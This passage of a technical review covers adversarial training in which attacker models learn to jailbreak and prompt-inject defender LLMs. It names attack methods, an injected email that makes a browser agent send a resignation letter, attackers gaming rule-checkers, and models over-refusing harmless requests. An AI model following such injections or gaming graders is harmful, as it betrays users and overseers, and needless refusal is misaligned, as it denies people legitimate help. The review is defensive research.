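| Qwen2.5-14B | 74.2% | 50.5% | 37.2% | 21.7% | 10.4% | 10.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 67.5% | 25.9% | 21.4% | 54.0% | 23.0% | 23.9% |

Self-play beat defender-only training on WildJailbreak for every model, but made no difference on DAN. WildJailbreak's disguised requests are closer to the training data than DAN's prompts are, because the training seeds came from the plain requests in the WildJailbreak collection. So the live attacker may have helped mostly against its own kind of rewriting.

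The comparison may also overstate the benefit of self-play. The researchers describe their training seeds as plain requests and reserve WildJailbreak's disguised requests for testing, so the defender-only models seem to have trained on no disguised prompts. The *WildTeaming at Scale* experiments showed that training on plain requests alone gives little protection against disguised ones. Some of self-play's advantage could therefore come from training on disguised prompts, rather than from the attacker changing. A defender trained on a fixed set of disguised prompts would help separate the two explanations, but the researchers' comparisons don't include one.

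They also tested the Qwen models with attacks that adapt to the defender. Against Qwen2.5-14B, self-play training lowered PAIR's success rate from 21.8% to 10.8% and that of AutoDAN, which evolves prompts by selection and mutation, from 17.0% to 10.5%. X-Teaming still succeeded on 66% of the 50 goals tested, down from 76%, a difference of five goals. Against the 7B model, X-Teaming's rate fell only from 88% to 80%. These tests compare self-play with the untrained model but not with defender-only training, so they can't show how much the live attacker contributed.

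The weak result on X-Teaming is unsurprising, because X-Teaming spreads a request over several harmless-looking questions and Self-RedTeam trains on single messages. La Malfa, Cohen and colleagues prove that a defender that sees only the current message must either sometimes help with a harmful plan or refuse innocent users, because the same question can be innocent in one conversation and supply the last step of a harmful plan in another. Self-RedTeam's defender can read earlier messages when it is in use, but its training gave it no practice at connecting them.

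A defender trained with WildGuard as the judge might have learned to produce replies that WildGuard rates as safe without becoming safer. To check, the researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B with Qwen3Guard, a newer classifier, instead. This model did better than the one trained with WildGuard on 8 of 11 safety measures, even on the tests that WildGuard scored. PAIR, AutoDAN and X-Teaming also used other judges. These results are fairly good evidence that the defender didn't merely learn one judge's quirks, although different judges can make the same mistakes. The researchers also argue that benchmarks such as DAN are independent of any judge because their prompts have predefined labels. This is less convincing, because a label on the prompt doesn't show whether the reply was harmful.

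### Costs in ability and time

Llama 3.1 8B scored 24.7% on AlpacaEval 2 before self-play training and 21.4% after. Defender-only training lowered the score to 22.6%, so most of the loss probably didn't come from self-play. The Qwen models kept or improved their scores. But all four models got worse at IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions that a program can check, such as a word limit. The share of prompts that Qwen2.5-14B followed fell from 80.4% to 74.3%, and Llama's share fell from 77.3% to 69.3%. Scores on general knowledge barely changed.

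The fifth model was a version of Llama 3.1 8B with its refusal behaviour removed. It gave harmful replies to 99.1% of WildJailbreak's disguised harmful requests before self-play and 24.0% after. Self-play can therefore teach a model to refuse almost from scratch, but this model also came to refuse about one in five disguised harmless requests.

Without the supervised loss, self-play took 44% to 48% longer than defender-only training. This roughly matches the 50% increase in training examples. Half of the seeds pass through the attacker, and each of those gives the model a second output to learn from. With the supervised loss, Llama took about three and a half hours on four H200 GPUs for either method, while Qwen2.5-7B took about 15% longer with self-play.

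### Whether the attacks stay varied

When Perez and colleagues trained an attacker against a fixed chatbot, the attacker settled on one kind of question. A defender that keeps learning should discourage this, because an attack stops earning rewards once the defender can resist it. To test this, Liu and colleagues also trained an attacker against a frozen defender, then had GPT-4o sort about 250 attacks from each method into the 35 tactics that WildTeaming identified.

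The attacker with the frozen defender used one tactic, surrounding the request with a detailed narrative, in 86.3% of its attacks. Self-RedTeam's most common tactic accounted for 29.8%. The researchers summarise variety as an effective number of tactics,

$$2^{H},\quad\text{where } H=-\sum_i p_i\log_2 p_i$$

and $p_i$ is the share of attacks that use tactic $i$. If an attacker used four tactics equally often, this would equal 4. It was 4.6 for Self-RedTeam and 1.9 for the other attacker. That is a real improvement, but five tactics still made up about 99% of Self-RedTeam's attacks.

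Evidence that the attacks are new is weaker. The researchers measured the attacks' perplexity, which is how surprising a text is to a language model, using the untrained model to score them. Self-RedTeam's attacks scored 24.7. In the main text, the comparison figure of 8.6 is for the attacker trained against a frozen defender, but in the appendix it is for the untrained model. If the appendix is right, the gap shows that training changed the attacker a lot, but not that self-play finds newer attacks than other methods do. Odd wording would also raise perplexity, even if the tactic were familiar.

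### One model or two

The practical argument for a single model is that it needs no more GPU memory than ordinary safety training. A separate attacker would either double the memory needed for model weights or force the developers to keep moving models on and off the GPUs. Liu and colleagues also argue that a model attacking itself will find its own weaknesses, whereas a defender trained against an outside attacker may overfit to that attacker's typical attacks.

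The second argument is open to doubt, because a model that can't recognise a disguised request as harmful may also fail to produce that disguise when it attacks. *The Target Agent Is Its Own Best Critic but a Poor Proposer* (2026) divides an attack on an AI agent into explaining why the last attempt failed and writing the next one. The agent under attack gave better explanations but was worse at writing attacks, partly because it refused to write them. The most successful of the designs compared used the agent's explanations and a separate attacker. These results come from attacking agents, not from a training loop, but they suggest that a model can explain its weaknesses better than it can exploit them.

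Refusals were a problem for Self-RedTeam too. When Llama 3.1 8B played the attacker, it refused to write the attack 25.3% of the time, while the Qwen models refused at most 0.11% of the time. Liu and colleagues attribute this to Llama's tendency to over-refuse, which it already had before self-play. Because the two roles share weights, the model's safety training carried over to the attacker. The defender still improved despite these refusals.

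La Malfa, La Malfa and colleagues (2026), in *The Attacker in the Mirror*, make a more general criticism. A Nash equilibrium assumes that each player can change its strategy while the other's stays fixed. With shared weights, a change that improves the attack can also change the defence. According to NeuronFeed's summary of the paper, *Researchers expose critical flaws in AI safety self play training methods*, they argue that the model ends up agreeing with itself, and that constant refusal is among the equilibria it can reach. That seems too strong a description of Self-RedTeam's results, since its Qwen models still answered at least 96% of disguised harmless requests. The Llama attacker's refusals are a clearer example of the problems sharing weights can cause.

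To fix this, they freeze the original model and train two LoRA adapters, small sets of extra weights, one for each role. This needs little more memory than a single model, and attack training no longer changes the defender's weights. According to NeuronFeed, tests on Qwen2.5 with 3 to 14 billion parameters showed that the resulting models beat ordinary self-play models when the researchers matched each method's attackers against the other's defenders. *Reflections and Fragments* applies the same design to conversations of several turns, using three larger models, and reports that the defenders also became more robust to attack goals not seen in training. AdvGame and MAGIC separate the roles further by training a different model for each. OpenAI also trains GPT-Red separately from its defenders and reports that training it against several different defenders at once makes its attacks more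 varied.

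## Training separate attackers and defenders

When one model plays both roles, safety training can stop it from attacking, as with Self-RedTeam's Llama attacker, which refused a quarter of its assignments. Two research groups avoid this by giving each role its own model. Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2026) introduce AdvGame in *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*. Like La Malfa, La Malfa and colleagues, they argue against sharing weights between the roles, adding that a model that can be prompted to write harmful attacks will be unsafe as a defender. Wen, He and colleagues (2026) similarly argue in *MAGIC* that the two roles' weight updates conflict. Neither group reports measuring this conflict. AdvGame's safety argument is also a little too strong, since a model that writes a disguised request for malware may still refuse to write the malware.

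A separate attacker can start from any model. For their Llama experiments, Paulus and colleagues used a version of Llama 3.1 8B with its refusal behaviour removed, which would be a poor starting point for a defender. Training a second model requires more hardware. They ran AdvGame on 16 H200 GPUs for up to 48 hours, or at most 768 GPU-hours, compared with about 14 for Self-RedTeam's Llama run. The two methods also differ in software and training length, so the second model accounts for only part of the difference in GPU-hours.

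### Aims that are not exactly opposed

In AdvGame, the attacker $\rho$ receives a seed prompt $s$ and its class $c$, which is harmful or harmless, and rewrites the seed as an attack $x$. The defender $\pi$ sees only $x$ and replies with $y$. Each model maximises its own objective:

$$\max_{\rho}\; \mathbb{E}\left[R_{\text{att}}(c,s,x,y)-\beta\log\frac{\rho(x\mid c,s)}{\rho_{\text{ref}}(x\mid c,s)}\right]$$

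$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\left[R_{\text{def}}(c,s,x,y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right]$$

$R_{\text{att}}$ and $R_{\text{def}}$ are the attacker's and defender's rewards, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over seeds, attacks and replies. The logarithm term penalises a model for drifting from a frozen copy made before training, which also keeps the attacks close to readable text. The size of the penalty is set by $\beta$.

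Paulus and colleagues object to the simplest choice, the zero-sum reward $R_{\text{att}}=-R_{\text{def}}$, because it makes the attacker's job too easy. Suppose the seed asks for a phishing email and the attack confuses the defender into producing gibberish. Gibberish is a bad refusal, so the defender scores poorly and a zero-sum attacker scores well without getting a phishing email, which would teach the attacker to cause gibberish.

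In AdvGame, the attacker instead tries to get the response that the defender should give to the opposite kind of seed. On a harmful seed, the defender tries to deflect by offering safe, related information instead of the harmful help, and the attacker tries to make it comply. On a harmless seed, the defender tries to comply and the attacker tries to make it deflect. A gibberish response neither complies nor deflects, so the attacker gains nothing by causing one. To win, the attacker has to make harmful requests look harmless or harmless ones look harmful.

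This game has exactly one Nash equilibrium, at least for idealised models that can represent any probability distribution. The penalty gives the defender a unique best response to each prompt, which doesn't depend on how often the attacker sends that prompt. The attacker then has a unique best response too. But the equilibrium doesn't guarantee safety. Under this penalty, the best defender multiplies the frozen copy's probability for each reply by a factor proportional to $e^{R/\beta}$. With $\beta=0.1$, the value used in training, a reply whose reward is lower by 1 becomes about 22,000 times less likely relative to the better reply, but its probability never reaches zero.

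### Comparing replies instead of scoring them

Paulus and colleagues doubt that a language model can give reliable scores to single replies, because there is no ground truth and the same score can mean different things in different contexts. They think it is better at choosing between two replies. Each training step therefore works as follows:

1. The attacker writes two versions of a seed prompt.
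2. The defender answers each version twice.
3. For each version, a judge picks the better answer, which gives the defender a preference pair.
4. The judge compares the two versions, looking at the better answer to each, and picks the more successful attack. This gives the attacker a preference pair.
5. Both models train on their pairs with a DPO loss.

The judge looks only at the better answer, so an attack gets little credit for one unlucky reply. The judge also checks whether each version still makes the same request as the seed, and a version that doesn't can never beat one that does. The attacks and replies come from running averages of each model's weights, which change more smoothly than the weights themselves.

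The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B on plain seed prompts from WildJailbreak. The table compares the results with those of Self-RedTeam. GCG is an attack that uses the defender's weights to search for a string of characters that jailbreaks it.

| Model | Measure | Untrained | Self-RedTeam | AdvGame |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | ASR, disguised harmful requests (WildJailbreak) | 69.6% | 41.1% | 8.5% |
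| | ASR, DAN | 36.3% | 36.3% | 10.3% |
| | ASR, PAIR | 45.0% | 37.2% | 7.2% |
| | ASR, GCG | 61.6% | 23.4% | 25.3% |
| | Disguised harmless requests answered | 100.0% | 98.4% | 94.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | ASR, disguised harmful requests (WildJailbreak) | 58.6% | 11.5% | 6.4% |
| | ASR, DAN | 49.3% | 32.3% | 42.0% |
| | ASR, PAIR | 42.5% | 23.7% | 9.1% |
| | ASR, GCG | 42.8% | 25.3% | 24.4% |
| | Disguised harmless requests answered | 98.8% | 72.8% | 69.9% |

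The results against PAIR are the most impressive, because PAIR adapts to the trained defender and was not part of training. AdvGame had no advantage over Self-RedTeam against GCG, whose attacks are usually unreadable, but Paulus and colleagues say they aimed only at attacks in natural language. The Llama defender also came to refuse about three in ten disguised harmless requests, which is a lot more than the "slightly decreased compliance" they describe.

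General ability was better preserved. Qwen's score on AlpacaEval 2 fell from 29.9% to 27.6%, while Llama's rose from 29.9% to 32.8%. The Llama version of Self-RedTeam scored only 13.1%, but Paulus and colleagues trained that version themselves, and Self-RedTeam's developers reported a much smaller loss. The comparison on Llama may therefore overstate AdvGame's advantage.

The researchers also removed one part of AdvGame at a time, using Qwen2.5-7B:

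| Version | ASR, HarmBench | ASR, disguised harmful requests | ASR, DAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 4.7% | 8.5% | 10.3% |
| Attacker learns only the output format | 5.1% | 16.6% | 15.0% |
| Judge scores one reply at a time | 14.1% | 30.8% | 20.7% |
| No running averages | 19.9% | 49.5% | 25.0% |

Training the attacker helped the least of the three. Training the defender against an attacker that never improved at jailbreaking still cut the ASR on disguised requests from 69.6% to 16.6%. This comparison, which Self-RedTeam's experiments did not include, suggests that most of the benefit of joint training comes from fresh disguised prompts and a good training signal, and less from an attacker that adapts.

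### Teaching the attacker first

MAGIC, from Shanghai AI Laboratory and two universities, also uses separate models, but keeps the game zero-sum apart from a reward for the attacker's formatting. It starts with supervised fine-tuning of the attacker on example rewrites, because an ordinary chat model often refuses to rewrite harmful requests. The harmful examples come from SORRY-Bench, which has 440 plain requests and 8,800 disguised versions made with 20 rewriting strategies. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote reasoning that could lead from the plain request to the disguised one. Wen and colleagues added 20,000 harmless prompts that another model had rewritten to look like attacks. After this training, the attacker can plan a rewrite before writing it.

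The attacker and the defender then take turns. While the attacker stays frozen, it writes one attack per seed, and the defender writes a group of replies to it. While the defender stays frozen, the attacker writes a group of attacks per seed and gets one reply to each. According to *DACE*, the two sides swap every 15 training steps, so neither falls far behind. Each update uses group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which compares every output's reward $r_i$ with the rest of its group:

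$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

Training makes outputs with a positive $A_i$ more likely and those with a negative $A_i$ less likely. Suppose the harm and refusal rewards are each +1 or −1, and the defender refuses a harmful request in three of four replies. The total rewards are 2, 2, 2 and −2, so the mean is 1 and the standard deviation is about 1.73. Each refusal has an $A_i$ of about 0.58, and the harmful reply has an $A_i$ of about −1.73. If all the rewards are equal, every $A_i$ is zero, so the attacker learns nothing from a seed on which all its attacks fail.

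#### The equilibrium claim

Wen and colleagues treat the game as sequential, because the defender sees the attack before it replies. Their solution is a subgame perfect equilibrium, in which the defender must give a best reply to every possible prompt, including those the attacker never sends. They assume that every prompt has some reply, such as a refusal, that earns the defender a reward of at least zero, and they prove that an equilibrium defender then never gives a reply with a negative reward.

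If the defender sometimes gave a reply with a negative reward, it could raise its average reward by giving the acceptable reply instead, so its strategy would not be a best response. This argument covers each individual reply, whereas Self-RedTeam's theorem bounds only the average reward for each prompt.

However, this argument does not depend on the attacker. The definition of the equilibrium already requires a defender that gives the best reply to every prompt, and such a defender is safe by the judge's standards however it was trained. The theorem therefore describes the goal of training but does little to show whether an attacker helps to reach it. Wen and colleagues accept that nobody can compute the exact equilibrium for a language model, and they approximate it with alternating training.

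#### What MAGIC achieved

On Qwen2.5-7B, MAGIC cut the attack success rate (ASR) on WildJailbreak's disguised harmful requests from 70.1% to 19.8%, while Self-RedTeam cut it to 44.2%. On DAN, MAGIC cut the ASR from 32.7% to 4.3%. Qwen3Guard judged these tests and also supplied the training reward, so the figures are probably too low. The same MAGIC defender's ASR on WildJailbreak is 46.7% with WildGuard as the judge and 26.2% with GPT-4o.

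Gains were smaller in tests that used GPT-4o as the judge and attacks that search against the defender. PAIR's success rate fell from 44.4% to 25.3%, and AutoDAN-Turbo's, which builds up a library of strategies as it attacks, fell from 75.0% to 54.7%. AdvGame reduced PAIR's success rate more, from 45.0% to 7.2%, though the two groups used different judges and attack settings.

MAGIC's own comparisons give a mixed picture of what the attacker contributes:

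| Version (Qwen2.5-7B) | ASR, disguised harmful requests | Disguised harmless requests answered | XSTest harmless requests answered | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 70.1% | 99.2% | 94.0% | 33.7% |
| No attacker, plain harmful prompts only | 12.7% | 49.6% | 99.6% | 34.5% |
| Frozen attacker | 12.7% | 91.6% | 81.2% | 23.5% |
| Base model as attacker, no attack training | 8.0% | 87.6% | 88.8% | 28.2% |
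| Full method | 19.8% | 96.8% | 94.5% | 33.2% |

The full method let through more harmful requests than any of the reduced versions, but it answered more disguised harmless requests and kept its general helpfulness. This may be because a trained attacker also looks for harmless prompts that the defender wrongly refuses, and the defender learns to answer those. Or the attacker may have weakened late in training, leaving the defender with little pressure to refuse. Later tests of MAGIC's attacker support the second explanation.

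### Mode collapse and forgetting

Joint training can stall if the attacker stops finding new kinds of attack or if the defender loses its resistance to old ones. *DACE* defines both problems so that developers can measure them. Its definitions use a grid of 120 cells, one for each combination of 12 kinds of harm, such as privacy violations, and the 10 attack styles from Rainbow Teaming. If $p_i$ is the share of the attacker's prompts in cell $i$, the attacker has collapsed when

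$$\frac{H(p)}{\log 120}<\tau,\qquad H(p)=-\sum_i p_i\log p_i$$

and a few cells hold most of the prompts. $H$ is the entropy, which is zero when every prompt falls in one cell and reaches its maximum, $\log 120$, when the prompts spread evenly. The developers choose the threshold $\tau$, which lies between 0 and 1.

To define forgetting, take the attacks that succeeded at an earlier step $t_0$ and call that set $\mathcal{H}_{t_0}$. The forgetting statistic is

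$$F(t_0,t)=\mathbb{E}_{x\in\mathcal{H}_{t_0}}\left[\text{ASR}_t(x)-\text{ASR}_{t_0}(x)\right]$$

where $\text{ASR}_t(x)$ is the chance that attack $x$ works on the defender at step $t$. The defender has forgotten if $F$ exceeds a small positive tolerance.

This definition misses a lot of forgetting. The set contains only attacks that worked at $t_0$, so $\text{ASR}_{t_0}$ is high. If those attacks worked 65% of the time at step 100, 5% at step 200 and 30% at step 300, then $F(100,300)$ is $0.30-0.65=-0.35$. This looks like an improvement, even though the defender lost much of its resistance between steps 200 and 300. Comparing the latest rate with the lowest rate since $t_0$ would show the 25-point loss.

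In training logs, an attacker in mode collapse may at first keep a high success rate while its entropy falls and its prompts start to share phrases. The success rate then drops suddenly once the defender learns to resist the attacker's main tactic. With GRPO, a growing share of the attacker's groups then have identical rewards, and those groups give it no learning signal. Forgetting doesn't show in the current attacker's success rate, because that attacker may have abandoned the old tactics. Developers see it only if they keep old attacks and retest them regularly. A success rate that rises and falls in a cycle can also mean that the attacker is returning to tactics the defender has forgotten.

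### Measuring the variety of attacks

Self-BLEU measures overlap in wording by scoring how many short word sequences each attack shares with the others, then averaging the scores. A score of 1 means the texts are identical, and a score near 0 means they overlap little. Embedding similarity compares meaning. A model converts each attack into a vector, and researchers average the cosine similarity between pairs, where 1 means that two vectors point in the same direction. Lower values on either measure suggest more variety.

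Both can miss repetition of a tactic. Two role-play attacks about different crimes may share few words and differ in meaning, although they rely on the same trick. The effective number of tactics, which the Self-RedTeam researchers also used, avoids this by counting tactics instead of comparing texts. With natural logarithms, it is the exponential of the entropy, $e^{H}$. If the shares are 90%, 5% and 5%, then

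$$H=-(0.9\ln 0.9+0.05\ln 0.05+0.05\ln 0.05)\approx 0.39$$

and $e^{0.39}$ is about 1.5, so the attacker is barely more varied than one with a single tactic. Five equal shares give exactly 5.

The result depends on how the attacks are categorized. *DACE* reports that MAGIC's attacker covered 45.8% of the 120 cells in its last 15 training steps, while the attacker trained with DACE's method covered 88.3%. The entropies were 3.38 and 3.46, which correspond to about 29 and 32 effective cells. Coverage exaggerated the difference because it counts a cell with one attack the same as a cell with hundreds. The cells also combine topic and style, and the seed prompts largely determine the topic, so an attacker that used one style for everything could still reach 12 effective cells. Calculating the effective number of styles separately would be more informative.

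Researchers also reward attackers for variety during training, but attackers can exploit that reward. He, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied two such attackers in *PIPETTE*, RL-Hammer and PISmith, which write indirect prompt injections. Extra rewards for different wording or different embeddings did not stop them from collapsing onto the same tactics, because an attacker can earn those rewards by rephrasing a sentence or adding unrelated text.

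This also mattered for defence in their experiment. During training, PISmith succeeded against the small model Qwen3-4B 68.75% of the time, and RL-Hammer 33.39%. But when the researchers trained a version of the model on each attacker's successful attacks, the PISmith version was less robust. The strongest of three unseen attacks succeeded against it 47.5% of the time, compared with 27.5% for the RL-Hammer version. An attacker's success rate is therefore a poor guide to whether to train on it, although this result covers only one defender and two attackers, which probably differ in more than the variety of their attacks.

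### Rewarding new strategies and replaying old attacks

DACE builds on MAGIC, and six of its nine authors also worked on MAGIC. It adds a reward for covering neglected parts of the grid, and a pool of old attacks for the defender to practise on. Before writing each attack, the attacker declares which cell it belongs to. The reward compares how much the attack raises the entropy of the archive $\mathcal{A}$ of successful attacks with the largest rise that any single attack could have caused:

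$$R_{\text{div}}(x)=\max\left(0,\;\frac{H(p_{\mathcal{A}\cup\{x\}})-H(p_{\mathcal{A}})}{\max_b\left[H(p_{\mathcal{A}\cup\{x_b\}})-H(p_{\mathcal{A}})\right]}\right)$$

Here $x_b$ is a hypothetical attack in cell $b$. Suppose the archive has three cells, holding 90, 5 and 5 attacks. Another attack in the largest cell would lower the entropy and earn 0, while one in either small cell would earn 1. Without the division, the reward would shrink as the archive grew, because one attack changes the entropy of a large archive very little. An attack that fails gets half the reward.

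The attacker could cheat by declaring a rare cell but writing a common kind of attack. To check for this, the DACE team had a separate classifier relabel 4,000 attacks at each of three points in training. It agreed with the attacker's declaration on 94% to 96% of them, with no downward trend, and the mismatched attacks earned no more reward than the rest.

Each of the defender's training batches mixes 64 new attacks with 32 replayed from the archive, where selection favours attacks that still seem to work. Replay adds about 25% to the number of attacks and replies the models must generate per round.

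The team then trained Qwen2.5-7B with one part of the method removed at a time. The "effective cells" in the table are the exponentials of the entropies the team reports for the end of training.

| Version | ASR, disguised harmful requests | Grid coverage | Effective cells | ASR of attacks archived around step 100 on the final defender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 6.8% | 100% | 75 | 7.3% |
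| No coverage reward | 15.0% | 34.7% | 12 | 9.4% |
| No replay | 16.0% | 99.1% | 70 | 24.5% |
| No teaching from examples first | 30.1% | 95.0% | 65 | 9.7% |

Each remedy mainly affected the problem it was meant to fix. Without the coverage reward, the attacker collapsed, but the defender still resisted old attacks fairly well. Without replay, the attacks stayed varied, but old ones worked more than three times as often as with the full method. The ASRs on disguised requests, 15.0% and 16.0%, were too similar to distinguish the two failures. Each of these variants was run only once, but three runs of the full method gave ASRs on disguised requests between 6.2% and 7.6%, so the larger gaps are probably real.

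The evidence on forgetting is less clear than it looks. Each version faced attacks from its own run, and those attacks may have differed in strength between runs. With replay, the final defender had also trained on some of the test prompts, so part of its advantage may come from memorizing them. New attacks in the old styles would be a better test.

Giving MAGIC's attacker the grid without the reward lowered the ASR only from 19.8% to 19.3%. The attacker still needs the initial examples, since without them the ASR was 30.1%, worse than MAGIC's 19.8%.

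The full method's advantage over MAGIC is real but smaller than in its headline figures. Qwen3Guard again served as both the reward and the judge, and the 6.8% rises to 25.7% when either WildGuard or GPT-4o is the judge. MAGIC scores 26.2% on the same test with GPT-4o, so the two are practically tied. DACE does better than MAGIC against attacks that search for weaknesses. On Qwen2.5-7B, PAIR succeeded 17.8% of the time against DACE and 25.3% against MAGIC. On Llama 3.1 8B, the rates were 7.2% and 20.9%. The multi-turn attack X-Teaming still broke the Qwen defender on 79.1% of goals, compared with 85.4% for MAGIC.

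A fixed grid also limits the reward to strategies that people have already named. An attack outside the grid can still enter the archive and train the defender, but it earns no coverage reward. PIPETTE, by He and colleagues, avoids the fixed list. It uses dictionary learning to break attacks into reusable components, and rewards a successful attack when the components found so far can't explain it. Across three models, attacks that adapt to the trained agent over many queries succeeded 0% to 10% of the time on AgentDojo, a test of agents that use tools. But PIPETTE collects attacks on the original agent before training it, so this result doesn't show how the reward would work against a defender that keeps changing.

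### Changing the opponent

*Active Attacks* gets variety by periodically training the defender to resist the attacks collected so far. Easy attacks then stop earning rewards, so the attacker has to look for harder ones. The method's developers compared it with GFlowNets, a training method that aims for variety by sampling attacks in proportion to their reward. Their cross-attack tests tried one method's attacks on a model trained to resist the other's. Periodic retraining raised the success rate against GFlowNets from 0.07% to 31.28% and needed only 6% more computing. The 31% is more meaningful than the developers' figure of a more than 400-fold gain, which is so large because the starting rate was close to zero. It suggests that the attacker found kinds of attack that the GFlowNet attacker had missed.

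With this method, if training on new attacks weakens the defender's resistance to old ones, the old tactics start earning rewards again and the attacker can go back to them. Population training, which Ma and colleagues used, addresses this by keeping earlier models as opponents. *CoER* (2026), a defence against indirect prompt injection, also trains with a historical population.

Saved attackers can write new prompts in their old style, so the defender can't pass by memorising particular texts, as it could with saved prompts. This seems especially useful for agents, where an injected instruction can appear in many kinds of document and call for many different actions. But using saved attackers requires storing the old models and running them during training, whereas DACE's archive is a list of at most 4,000 prompts that fits in ordinary memory. Population training can also train an attacker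 against several defenders, as OpenAI did with GPT-Red.

### Reading a table of checkpoints

Diao and colleagues' table of every attacker against every defender showed progress that was not visible on the diagonal alone. Developers can build the same kind of table from checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during training, as long as every cell uses the same seed prompts and judge. The invented table below shows the opposite case, in which the diagonal looks excellent but training has gone wrong.

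| | Defender 1 | Defender 2 | Defender 3 | Defender 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker 1 | 50% | 15% | 12% | 38% |
| Attacker 2 | 70% | 45% | 10% | 8% |
| Attacker 3 | 75% | 60% | 40% | 9% |
| Attacker 4 | 30% | 20% | 10% | 5% |

On the diagonal, the ASR falls from 50% to 5%. But in the top row, attacker 1 succeeds 12% of the time against defender 3 and 38% against defender 4, so the defender has lost some of its resistance to the earliest attacker. In the first column, attacker 4 does worse than attacker 3 against the same defender, so the attacker has weakened. A developer who saw only the final ASR of 5% would probably stop training and release defender 4.

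Wen and colleagues made such a table for MAGIC, using 320 HarmBench requests. The attacker improved at first, then found fewer and fewer attacks that worked, and the results stabilized. They interpret this as the game approaching an equilibrium.

*DACE* gives good reason to doubt that. It tested MAGIC's attacker on four models that had not been part of the attacker's training, including Gemini 2.5 Flash. The attacker's average success rate fell from 43.9% at step 150 to 14.3% at step 300, below the 33.5% of an untrained attacker. A stable table may therefore simply reflect an attacker that had stopped being a threat.

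In DACE's own table, the attack success rate (ASR) rises with the attacker's round against every defender and falls with the defender's round against every attacker. It stays between 1.6% and 3.4% when both come from the same round, and never exceeds 1.9% when an earlier attacker faces a later defender, so both seem to improve without forgetting what they learned in earlier rounds. The attacker also became more effective against the four outside models, reaching an ASR of 67.7% by step 300, so a weak attacker doesn't explain the low same-round rates.

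In the outside tests, the untrained attacker succeeded against DACE's finished defender 10.3% of the time, while DACE's own final attacker succeeded only 5.3% of the time. *DACE* treats this as a sign of a strong defence. It also suggests that the defender is best at resisting the opponent it trained with, since a less capable attacker succeeded about twice as often. A table containing only checkpoints from one run can't show this, so it needs at least one attacker and one defender from outside the training loop.

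With ten checkpoints of each model and 320 requests, testing every attacker checkpoint against every defender checkpoint takes 32,000 attacks, each of which needs a reply and a verdict. Saving fewer checkpoints reduces this number, but the tests can then miss a lapse that begins and ends between two checkpoints.

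## Running the loop for a deployed model

Most of the defenders in these experiments were small open models that no company relied on. People can attack a live product at any time, so its developer has to release each fix quickly. OpenAI has published two detailed accounts of running the loop under these conditions, one for a single product and one for its main models.

### The Atlas browser agent

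In December 2025, OpenAI described a loop in which the defender is its ChatGPT Atlas browser agent, which reads web pages and clicks and types for the user. The attacker is a language model that OpenAI trained with reinforcement learning to write indirect prompt injections.

Before the attacker commits to an injection, it can test drafts in a simulator, which runs the browser agent on each draft and returns a full trace of the agent's reasoning and actions. The attacker then revises the draft and runs it again, often several times. The trace is more useful than just success or failure because it can show which part of a failed injection led the agent to treat it as suspicious. Outsiders can't get this trace because OpenAI doesn't show users the agent's full reasoning.

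In one attack, a malicious email contains instructions for the agent to send a resignation letter to the user's chief executive. When the user later asks for an out-of-office reply, the agent reads the email and sends the resignation instead. According to OpenAI, most earlier automated red-teaming produced simpler failures, such as outputting a particular phrase or making a single unwanted tool call, while this attacker could steer the agent through harmful tasks of tens or hundreds of steps. The attacker doesn't learn whether such a task worked until the end, and OpenAI chose reinforcement learning partly because it can handle delayed rewards. The attacker also found strategies that had not appeared in OpenAI's human red-teaming or in outside reports.

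When the attacker finds a new class of successful attacks, OpenAI trains an updated agent against it, prioritizing attacks that the current agent fails to resist. By the time of the announcement, OpenAI had released one such retrained agent to all Atlas users. Engineers also use the traces to find fixes outside the model, such as better monitoring or different safety instructions. If OpenAI sees outsiders using a new technique, it can also feed that technique into the loop.

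It is hard to judge how much this helped, because the announcement gives no success rates from before or after the retraining. OpenAI doesn't expect that anyone will ever completely solve prompt injection. It advises users to keep the agent logged out of accounts it doesn't need, read its confirmation requests carefully, and avoid broad instructions that let it take whatever action seems necessary.

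### Turning ordinary tasks into attack environments

GPT-Red, which OpenAI announced in July 2026, is a more general attacker. OpenAI trained it mainly on direct and indirect prompt injections, with some jailbreaks, across many kinds of agent.

The loop needs a large supply of realistic situations to attack. OpenAI argues that existing collections of attacks, whether from people, prompted language models or live products, are too small, so a model trained on them soon overfits to their patterns. It therefore converts the tasks it already uses to teach its models ordinary skills into attack environments. For example, when an agent calls a search tool to answer a question, the environment pauses while the attacker edits one of the results. The agent still has to answer the question, and the attacker tries to make it do something else, such as upload private data. OpenAI can convert many kinds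 of tool-using task this way, so the supply of attack environments grows as it trains its models on new kinds of work.

| Environment | What the attacker controls |
|---|---|
| Web browsing | The text of one website |
| Connected services such as Gmail | One email or calendar description |
| General tool use | The output of one tool that returns outside content |
| Coding | Selected files, or the output of one tool |
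| Using a computer through screenshots | A fixed region of a web page, such as an advertisement |
| Search results and documents with images | One image, which it adds or replaces |
| Direct injection | One message with less authority than the rules it tries to break |
| Jailbreaks | The user's side of a conversation, over one or more turns |

In the agent environments, the attacker can't edit privileged files such as AGENTS.md, which holds users' standing instructions for coding agents, because agents should obey those instructions. The attacker usually sees the user's latest message and the original content of whatever it may edit. When it replaces an image, the new one must keep the facts the agent needs for its task. For example, it might replace a financial document with a scanned page that has the same figures and an added malicious note. Automatic checks, some done by programs and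 others by language models, reject attacks that break these rules.

In the direct injection environments, the defender has rules such as never revealing a PIN, and a program usually checks whether the defender broke them. The attackers learned to exploit these checks. In one example, the rules banned symbols and emojis, and the attacker asked for a reply in Chinese, which the program counted as a violation. In another, the defender had to write valid JSON, a structured data format, and the attacker asked for at least 50 nested levels so that the defender would lose count of the brackets. Neither failure shows that the defender was tricked into obeying the wrong person. OpenAI says its attackers commonly use ambiguous edge cases like the first one, so some recorded failures probably reflect strict grading or poor counting.

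In the jailbreak environments, a rubric measures how close the defender's answer comes to the most harmful answer possible. OpenAI added two filters to stop the attacker from exploiting the rubric. One rejects attacks that already contain the forbidden content and ask only for something like a translation, since the user would learn nothing new from the answer. The other rejects conversations that a real user would be unlikely to have.

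### How GPT-Red trains

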